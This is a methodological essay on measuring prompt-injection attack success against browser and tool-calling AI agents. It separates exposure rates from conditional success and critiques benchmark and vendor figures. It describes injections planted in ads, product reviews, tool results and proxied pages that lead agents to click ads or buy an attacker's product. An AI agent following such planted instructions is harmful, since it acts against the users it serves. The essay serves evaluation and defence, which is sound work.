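However, exposure also depends on how the attacker delivers the injection. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) put it in an advertisement on pages the agent was already visiting. On the browser tasks of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, the older GPT-4o clicked the ad in 80% to 86% of runs, typically at about its second step. Without the ad, it completed only 8% to 10% of the same tasks. This agent was very weak but didn't look safe, because it didn't have to navigate to the injection and the attack needed only one click.

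The next table adds StakeBench, a benchmark from *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It is built on WebArena's shop replica, and its injections are in product reviews.

| Test | Environment | How the agent meets the injection | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Web* | One mock site | The user asks about the page that holds it | The harmful action happens | 80% to 100% |
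| *AdInject* | WebArena-style replicas | It pops up as an ad | The agent clicks the ad | 31% to 94% |
| StakeBench | Shop replica | The agent finds the product and reads its reviews | The agent carries out the attacker's goal | 42% to 69% |

The models, attacks and definitions of success all differ, so the last column can't show how the realism of the environment affects an agent's resistance. That would require testing the same agent in each environment.

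### The same agent in three environments

Suppose a tester runs one agent on the same tasks, with the same injections, in three environments.

| Environment | Exposure rate | Overall ASR | Exposure-conditioned ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock page | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Replica | 60% | 18% | 30% |
| Live site | 45% | 9% | 20% |

The attack succeeded in 30% of runs on the mock page and 18% of runs on the replica. Exposure accounts for the whole difference, because the agent reached the injection in 60% of replica runs and the attack succeeded in 30% of those.

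It can't account for the whole fall from 18% to 9%. If attacks had still succeeded in 30% of exposed runs on the live site, the overall ASR would have been 13.5%. On this calculation, lower exposure explains 4.5 of the nine points and the lower conditional rate explains the rest. (The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the conditional rate falls first, the ASR drops from 18% to 12%, which leaves only three points for exposure.)

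The drop to 20% could mean that the agent resists better on live sites, but it could also come from a different mix of tasks among the exposed runs. Suppose half of the tasks have a short route to the injection and half a long one, and that attacks succeed in 10% of exposed runs on short routes and 50% on long ones. The agent reaches every injection on the mock page and 60% of those in each group on the replica, so the conditional ASR is 30% on both. On the live site, it reaches 67.5% of the injections on short routes but only 22.5% of those on long ones. Three quarters of its exposed runs are now on short routes, so the conditional ASR falls to 20%, although the agent is as resistant as before. Standardising the mix of tasks, as in a comparison of two agents, would bring the rate back to 30%.

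There are several other possible explanations:

- The attacker's goal may be harder to finish. A live site might ask for the password again before it changes an email address, so the agent is diverted as often but completes fewer attacks.
- The harness may cut off the injection on longer live pages, in runs that the tester still counts as exposed.
- The site may shorten, collapse or filter the attacker's post.
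- The agent may apply stricter rules to a bank or shop it recognises than to an unfamiliar test address.
- The difference may be chance.

In tests of ordinary size, chance could plausibly explain the difference in success rates. With 200 attacked runs in each environment, the replica would give 36 successes in 120 exposed runs (30%) and the live site 18 in 90 (20%). The 95% intervals, about 23% to 39% and 13% to 29%, overlap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 20%, a tester would need roughly 290 exposed runs in each environment, which at these exposure rates means about 480 attacked runs on the replica and 650 on the live site.

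### Buying exposure with easier tasks

A tester can raise exposure without changing the environment by giving the agent easier tasks. Evtimov and colleagues chose simple user tasks for WASP, such as adding a thumbs-up to a given issue, and their test software first directs the agent to the page with the injection. They also ran the agents, without injections, on the original WebArena tasks for the same two sites. Those tasks often require searching or finding an unfamiliar menu.

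| Model and harness | WebArena tasks completed, no injection | WASP user tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| o1, tool calling | 21% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, page text | 19% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, page text and screenshots | 14% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini, page text | 11% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, full desktop | 2% | 56% |

The two columns differ both in their tasks and in whether there is an attack. An injection is more likely to disrupt the user's task than to help with it, so the attack probably narrows the gap. The much higher completion rates in WASP must therefore come mainly from its easier tasks.

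These are completion rates, not exposure rates, but many of the Claude agent's failures on WebArena tasks probably came early, because it had to log itself in and then tended to forget its starting address. The GPT-4o harness started the agent logged in and let it go straight to an address. If the injections had been on the pages the WebArena tasks lead to, the Claude agent would probably have missed most of them. Because overall ASR can't exceed the exposure rate, the agent's ASR could then have been very low even if it was no better at resisting injections.

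Easy tasks are suitable for studying what agents do after exposure, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often attacks would succeed on the harder tasks people give their agents, because the exposure rate on easy tasks doesn't apply to harder ones.

These agents date from 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. But the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's 78.4% on the ordinary tasks in *ANGLER* and Claude's 2% can't be used to measure progress, because most of it could come from the choice of tasks and harness. GPT-4o completed 62.2% of the *ANGLER* tasks but only 14% to 19% of the WebArena ones. A current agent's exposure rate has to be measured in clean runs on the tasks in question.

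### Injections further along the route

More realistic sites often put more steps between the starting page and the injection. StakeBench directly tests the effect of those steps. The full benchmark has 264 cases, which Wang, Li and colleagues ran three times with each of four combinations of agent and model, for 3,168 attacked runs on the shop replica. To test the effect of the extra steps, they used one browser agent, Browser Use, and attacks meant to make it buy the attacker's product. They varied only where the agent started: the shop's homepage, the search results, the product page, or the injected review itself.

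Attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time when the agent started at the review and 70.8% when it started from the homepage. After inspecting the runs, Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to failures before exposure, not to a change in how the agent responds to the injection. If attacks succeed in 97.2% of exposed runs from either start, the agent must have reached the review in about 73% of the runs from the homepage, a figure researchers could check by logging exposure.

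Other results fit their explanation. In one of the purchase attacks, the success rate with Browser Use was 100% with GPT-5 but 63.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could make Gemini look more resistant. Each figure covers 36 runs, so 13 attacks on Gemini failed. In 11 of Gemini's runs, the judge found that the agent hadn't properly completed the user's task. The scoring rules count buying the attacker's product as completing the task, because the user has told the agent to follow the reviews, so most of these 11 runs were probably among the 13 failed attacks. This suggests that the attacks failed more often because the agent broke down than because it read the review and still bought the right product, although some of the breakdowns may have happened after it read the review.

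The 97.2% figure is for an unusually favourable attack. When the attacker's product belonged to a different category from the one the user wanted, the success rate with Browser Use fell from 70.8% to 30.6%. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, it fell to 5.6%. The agent presumably reached the review by much the same route in each case, so most of these drops must come from what happened after exposure. Comparisons between environments therefore need to use the same agent and the same attacker goals in each.

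*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* gives a fuller account of late injections, although its agents call tools and don't operate a browser. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 20 scenarios with the injection in each of the first five tool results, and classified every failure as an injection that the agent resisted or never reached. It also reports the log-odds of success, with one added to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero:

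$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{S+1}{N-S+1}$$

| Tool result with the injection | Never reached | Resisted | Followed | Log-odds | ASR among exposed runs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0.37 | 67% (12 of 18) |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 | −1.22 | 57% (4 of 7) |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 | −1.85 | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 | −3.05 | 0% (0 of 4) |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 | −3.05 | 0% (0 of 1) |

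The fall from 0.37 to −3.05 is weak evidence of a steep rise in resistance, because 16 of the 20 runs at the fourth position never reached the injection. Every scenario needs only three tools, so an agent could see a fourth or fifth result only by making unnecessary calls. The value of −3.05 also depends on the sample size, since the formula gives −3.05 for zero successes in 20 runs and about −5.3 for zero in 200.

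The first drop in successes happened almost entirely because the agent reached the injection less often. At the second position, the agent reached the injection in seven runs, and the injection succeeded in four of them. If the agent had followed the injections it reached as often as it did at the first position, there would have been between four and five successes.

The results for later positions are less clear. The study concludes that resistance doesn't change with depth, because the number of resisted injections (6, 3, 5, 4 and 1) shows no consistent trend. But far fewer runs reach the later injections, and the share of exposed runs in which the agent resists rises from 33% to 43%, 71% and then 100% at the last two positions. The agent may therefore resist late injections more often, perhaps because it has nearly finished the user's task, but the evidence is weak because the last three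 positions have only 12 exposed runs in total.

The labels may also exaggerate how often agents resist injections placed late in the tool sequence. The study counts an agent as exposed if it made at least as many tool calls as the injection's position. An agent that called the first tool three times would count as having resisted an injection in the third tool's result, even if it never called that tool.

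The same study found a 0% ASR for Claude Haiku 4.5 at every position. Even with the injection in the first tool result, the model answered without calling any tool in nine of 20 runs. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and never followed the injection. This is some evidence of resistance, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

In StakeBench, agents seem to have missed late injections because they failed before reaching them, whereas the tool-calling agents in the other study often missed them because they finished the user's task early. For instance, when GPT-4o-mini was asked what meetings the user had that week, it checked the calendar and answered without opening the contact list that held the injection. A more capable agent would reach more of the injections in StakeBench, but it might never need to open that contact list.

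### Pairing simulated and live runs

As of late 2026, no published test appears to have run the same browser agents on the same tasks in simulated and live settings and logged exposure in both, though one may exist. The closest is by Hashmi and colleagues, who ran their web agent on 150 tasks in a simulated web and then in a real Chromium browser. However, the browser showed the same synthetic pages, and all the attacks took place in the simulator. Their results therefore show how ordinary task performance carries over to a real browser, but not how exposure to injections does.

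The untrained agent succeeded in both the simulator and the browser on 23.1% of attempts, and only in the simulator on another 51.8%. After three rounds of capability training, those shares were 42.9% and 36.4%. The versions from all three rounds beat the untrained agent in both settings, and the last version did best. But the first-round version scored slightly higher than the second in the simulator (78.0% to 77.1%) and much lower in the browser (31.8% to 43.6%), so a simulator may be unreliable for choosing between similar versions. The three rounds of training also raised completion by only 4.4 points in the simulator, compared with 18.9 points in the browser, where a stricter check decided whether the agent had succeeded. If measured capability can differ this much between the two settings, exposure rates from a simulator may also be far from those in a browser.

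Zhang and colleagues added planted text to their research agents' search results and also measured the share of retrieved pages with content that ordinary users could post. It was 16.7% for Co-STORM, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. These figures help show how often an agent's normal work takes it to pages where an attacker could write, which a replica with one planted post can't show.

*IPI-proxy* (2026) offers a similar method for browser agents, using a program that sits between the agent's browser and the web. When the agent requests a chosen address, the program adds an injection to the returned page, so the site's other visitors never see it. A separate server records any request the agent sends because of the injection, which confirms that the attack worked. A tester could send both replica and live traffic through the same program with the same injections. She would still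 have to check that the injection appears in the model's input, because one of the program's techniques keeps the text out of screenshots.

*MobileProbe* (2026) tests agents that operate phone apps, using an attack that also logs exposure. A monitoring app tracks the screen, displays the injection when the agent opens the target page, and hides it when the agent leaves. For each task, the app records whether the injection ever appeared. The same record from a replica and a live site would fill in the exposure column of the three-environment table.

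Another option is to test separately whether agents reach an injection and whether they resist it. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) tests attacks on coding agents in a closed local network with its own search engine and 56 simulated business systems, and separately examines whether agents would find and use the fraudulent content on the public web. The local tests count an attack as successful if either of up to two attempts works, so a live test that allowed only one attempt would tend to produce a lower success rate for that reason alone.

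Paired tests also need an estimate of how often the harm occurs without the injection. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports how often planted cues reached each model, and how often the harmful behaviour occurred in runs where the cue never arrived. Agents can pay the wrong party or write to an app they shouldn't touch even without an injection. Such mistakes may be more common on a cluttered live site than on a clean replica, and counting them as successful injections would overstate the live ASR. Running a control with harmless text in both environments would measure how often they occur.

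## Reporting the result and reading other people's figures

A tester can report a test in a few lines by giving the count at each stage. Suppose she plants an injection in each of 50 tasks and runs the agent four times on each, for 200 attacked runs. The agent reaches the injection in 120 runs, starts to act on it in 48, and completes the attacker's goal in 18. She also runs the agent four times on each task without the injection.

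| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| Diversion given exposure | 48 of 120 | 40% | 32% to 49% |
| Completion given diversion | 18 of 48 | 37.5% | 25% to 52% |
| Exposure-conditioned ASR | 18 of 120 | 15% | 10% to 22% |
| Overall ASR | 18 of 200 | 9% | 6% to 14% |
| Clean utility, same tasks | 110 of 200 | 55% | 48% to 62% |

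Clean utility on the same tasks belongs in the table because it shows how much of a low ASR might come from inability.

The intervals show how much of a difference between two agents could be due to chance. These Wilson intervals are too narrow because the four runs of each task are correlated. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, the interval for the overall ASR would widen to roughly 4% to 17%.

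The counts also depend on how she ran the test, so she should report the following conditions:

| Condition | Example | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure criterion | The injection was in the page content that the harness received, before any filter acted | A looser criterion adds runs to the denominator and lowers the 15% |
| Step budget | 40 steps, which nine runs used up | With more steps, the agent might reach more injections and finish more attacks |
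| Technical failures | Six runs repeated after the test server crashed, and three agent crashes kept as failed attacks | Dropping runs without saying so changes every rate |
| Number of seeds | Four independent runs per task, attacked and clean | 200 runs of 50 tasks carry less information than one run of 200 tasks |
| Attempts per injection | One, with fixed text | An attacker who can revise the text and retry will succeed more often |

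Damianakis and Psounis likewise recommend stating the attempt budget behind each figure. The budget matters a lot when reading results from developers, who often allow the attacker 10, 100 or 200 attempts.

### Reading a paper that gives only an overall rate

Many papers report an overall ASR but no exposure log. The exposure-conditioned ASR can't be lower than the overall figure, because it divides the same successes by the same number of runs or fewer.

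If the paper also gives clean utility, a reader can sometimes work out an upper limit. Suppose the agent can't finish the user's task without passing the injection point. Then every clean run that finishes the task has also reached that point, so the exposure rate is at least as high as the clean utility. This gives

$$\text{overall ASR} \;\le\; \text{exposure-conditioned ASR} \;\le\; \frac{\text{overall ASR}}{\text{clean utility}}$$

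with a ceiling of 100%. For an overall ASR of 5% and a clean utility of 40%, the conditional rate is between 5% and 12.5%. In the 200-run example, a reader who knew only the 9% and the 55% would get a range of 9% to about 16%, which contains the true figure of 15%.

Like an estimate of exposure from clean runs, the upper limit assumes that the clean and attacked runs used the same tasks, harness, step budget and defences, and that the agent saw no sign of the injection before reaching it. Suppose the clean runs allowed 100 steps and the attacked runs only 30, and the shorter budget cut exposure from 40% to 20%. The conditional rate would then be 25%, twice the supposed upper limit.

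The most doubtful assumption is usually that the agent has to encounter the injection to finish the task. An agent that can comment on a GitLab issue without reading the description might finish 70% of its tasks but encounter the injection in only 10% of runs. With an overall ASR of 5%, its conditional rate would be 50%, but the formula would give a maximum of about 7%.

The exposure logs in *MetaPI* can be used to check the formula, though they cover tool-calling agents rather than browser agents. For the spotlighted agent on customer-service tasks, the overall ASR of 20.0% and clean utility of 92.6% give a range of 20.0% to 21.6%, and the logged success rate among exposed runs was 20.5%. For Meta-SecAlign on AppWorld, the formula gives 2.1% to 9.1%, but the logged rate was 25%. That agent completed 22.9% of the user tasks in clean runs but reached the injection in at most 8.3% of attacked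 runs. It may have finished some tasks without meeting the injection, or the tasks it could finish may have carried few of the attacks. Chance may also have contributed, since the 25% comes from one success in four exposed runs.

If a paper reports utility under attack but not clean utility, the reader can put utility under attack into the same formula, provided the agent still has to reach the injection to finish the task. This figure comes from the attacked runs, so the reader doesn't have to assume anything about how clean and attacked runs compare. But it is usually lower than clean utility, so the range is usually wider.

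The range does not account for uncertainty in its two inputs. If the 5% comes from 10 successes in 200 runs and the 40% from 80 completions in 200, taking the unfavourable end of each 95% interval raises the upper limit from 12.5% to about 27%. An overall ASR of 0% can mislead, because the formula then gives an upper limit of 0% for any agent that finishes at least one task. With 200 attacked runs and a clean utility of 5%, a reader can count on only about ten exposed runs, and no successes in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%.

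### Anthropic's browser figures

Anthropic began publishing browser results in 2025, when it tested its Chrome extension on 123 cases representing 29 attack scenarios. Without mitigations, the ASR was 23.6%. That matches 29 successes out of 123, so the denominator probably included every test case.

At the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported ASR as a percentage of the attacks that each model encountered. The attacker could combine known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 8.0% on its own and 1.4% with the newest safeguards, which include classifiers that scan outside content for injections. Anthropic did not report an exposure rate with these figures. The number of attempts per result ranges from about 2,200 to 3,200. If every model faced the same environments, some of that variation could come from attacks that a model never encountered.

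In June 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's newest model in a browser 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged, and described the figure as a share of all injection attempts. The figure comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, where Anthropic describes its tests of that model. Anthropic defines the rate there as successful injections out of those the model viewed, and explains that models navigate differently and won't encounter every injection. So 31.5% is an exposure-conditioned ASR, and the overall ASR was the same or lower. If the model had viewed 80% of the injections, for example, the overall ASR would have been about 25%.

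The caption to the results describes the per-attempt rate as covering all attempts across 129 environments, with ten attempts in each, but some of the published percentages can't come from a denominator of 129. For Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking (written reasoning before the model acts), attacks succeeded at least once in 74.2% of scenarios. A count of 95 out of 129 would give 73.6% and 96 would give 74.4%, while 95 out of 128 gives 74.2%. The 10.8% for Claude Mythos Preview without thinking fits 13 out of 120, but no count out of 129. Some models therefore seem to have been scored on fewer than 129 scenarios, perhaps because they never viewed the injection in the others or because runs crashed.

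Professional red-teamers (people hired to attack a system) developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then transferred them to the other models, so VentureBeat was wrong to describe the attacker as adapting in real time. Anthropic warns that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8, so 31.5% may understate how often an attacker could succeed by targeting that model directly.

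The same test gives a much higher figure when counted by scenario, with at least one of ten attempts succeeding in 62.8% of scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 31.5% chance of success, that share would have been about 98%, so the successes must cluster in certain scenarios. In the scenarios with at least one success, about half of the attempts succeeded, assuming every scenario had the same number of attempts.

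Safeguards reduced the rates for Opus 4.8 with thinking to 0.5% of attempts and 3.9% of scenarios. VentureBeat points out that these safeguards come with Anthropic's own browser products, and that developers who use the model through the API don't get them. The 31.5% figure is more relevant to those developers, although their own harness could raise or lower it.

For Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic changed the design. It selected 110 environments so that the model would always encounter the attack, and ran the agent in its Claude Cowork product. Without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, or 2.64%, in 10 of the 110 scenarios. The percentage matches 29 successes in 1,100 attempts, at ten attempts per scenario. Because every attempt is meant to encounter the attack, the overall and conditional rates should be the same. With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, no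 attack succeeded.

This design avoids the problem of missed injections, but it provides no evidence about how often the agent would reach one. Selecting environments by whether the model meets the attack may also favour injections that are easy to reach. No whole number of successes in 1,100 attempts gives the 0.28% listed for Claude Sonnet 5 or the 6.04% for Claude Fable 5, so each of those rates probably comes from slightly fewer attempts.

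The 2.64% also combines results from two models, because the product passes a session to an older model when a cyber or biology classifier blocks a request. This happened in about 16% of attempts, which produced 21 of the 29 successes. The success rate was roughly 12% in attempts with a fallback and 0.9% in the others. The two groups may contain different attacks, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between the models. Still, 2.64% is a fair figure for the product but a poor one for Fable 5.1 alone. Testers whose product can switch models should log which model was running when the agent encountered the injection.

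The tests that produced the 31.5% and 2.64% figures used different environments and harnesses. One excludes missed injections after the fact, while the other tries to prevent them. The fall between the figures is therefore not evidence of a twelvefold improvement between two models. Only results within one card can reasonably be compared. On the September test, for instance, Claude Opus 5's rate was 2.09% and Fable 5's was 6.04%.

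A headline figure of 0% omits even more of this detail. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% across 129 scenarios. Opus 4.8 had already reached 0% in one configuration, with safeguards on and thinking off, so readers need to know which configuration produced the new result. Even if the agent encountered the injection in every scenario, 0 successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true scenario-level rate of up to about 3%. In Anthropic's September test, attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios.

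The 2.64% figure is for Fable 5.1, which is no longer Anthropic's latest Fable model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced its successor in November 2026. Anthropic has also released Claude Opus 5.5, which matches or outperforms Opus 5 on every prompt injection test covered in the summary of its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

### OpenAI and Google

VentureBeat found no comparable browser figure in the OpenAI and Google documents it reviewed in spring 2026. OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, down from 0.998 for its predecessor, against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the ASR rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. But without an exposure rate, a reader can't tell how many of the failed attacks the model read and resisted.

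Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no number. Damianakis and Psounis cite a later Google result, from tool-use scenarios rather than browsing. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts at each, a scenario-level ASR of 40%. When the attacker could use only one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in 36% of scenarios, so the general search had evidently missed many attacks that a narrower search could find.

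The 40% for Gemini 3.8 Flash is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 31.5%, which is the share of attempts that succeeded. If an attacker makes $k$ attempts at every scenario, a scenario-level rate of $s$ is compatible with any per-attempt rate between $s/k$ and $s$. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the per-attempt rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 40%.

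Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a test environment for auto browse, the browser agent in Chrome. The agent visits real web addresses, but a program intercepts each request and returns a synthetic site, partly because an agent that notices it is in a test may behave differently. Testers can place an injection in the text, images or accessibility labels at any step of a task. Because the agent may not reach the later steps, any success rate from this environment should be reported with an exposure rate for each position.

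The main published figures compare as follows. All the Anthropic rates are for the model without added safeguards.

| Source and model | Figure | Denominator | Do runs start at the injection? | Exposure or clean utility given with it? | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | Attacks the model encountered | Apparently not always | Neither | Attempt |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% and 62.8% | Injections the model viewed | Not always, since it can miss some | Neither | Attempt and scenario |
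| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | 2.64% and 10 of 110 | Attempts in environments chosen to ensure exposure | Not specified | Exposure intended to be 100%, no clean utility | Attempt and scenario |
| VentureBeat on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Score of 0.963 | Known attacks on connectors | No browser test | Neither | One overall score |
| VentureBeat on Google's Gemini 3 | None | None | No published figure | Neither | None |

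The missing clean utility figure matters less when the denominator already excludes runs where the agent never reached the injection, but some of the remaining attacks could still have failed because the agent was unable to carry them out. This effect is probably small for most of Anthropic's models, since they are capable agents, but readers can't check that from the browser results.

### The case against more metrics

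Extra measurements cost money. Damianakis and Psounis note that each attempt requires a full agent run, and matching every attacked run with a clean one would double the number of runs. The increase is smaller when a tester tries many injections on the same tasks, because one set of clean runs serves them all. Testing ten injections on each of 50 tasks, with four runs of each, would take 2,000 attacked runs and only 200 clean ones, an increase of 10%. Logging exposure adds little expense, since it mostly means searching text that the harness already handles.

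Developers also have good reasons to keep their logs private. The logs can contain confidential instructions to the model or working attacks that others could copy, and future models might train on a published test. Developers can still publish counts of exposed runs without revealing any of this. A table with one row per task, identified by number instead of name, can list how many runs reached each stage, which is enough for readers to resample whole tasks and calculate intervals.

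The more serious objection is that every new rate gives the author another chance to pick a flattering one. For Opus 4.8 in a browser, a vendor could quote 0.0% and a critic could quote 62.8%, and both would be correct. The tester in the 200-run example could report the 9% and leave out the 15%.

Publishing the raw counts largely answers this objection, because a reader can use 200, 120, 48 and 18 to calculate every rate for the attacked runs, whichever one the author puts in the headline. But an author who publishes the counts can still choose a loose exposure criterion, a lenient judge of diversion or a convenient set of tasks after seeing the results. She should therefore fix these choices and the headline rate before the attacked runs begin, and publish them with the counts.
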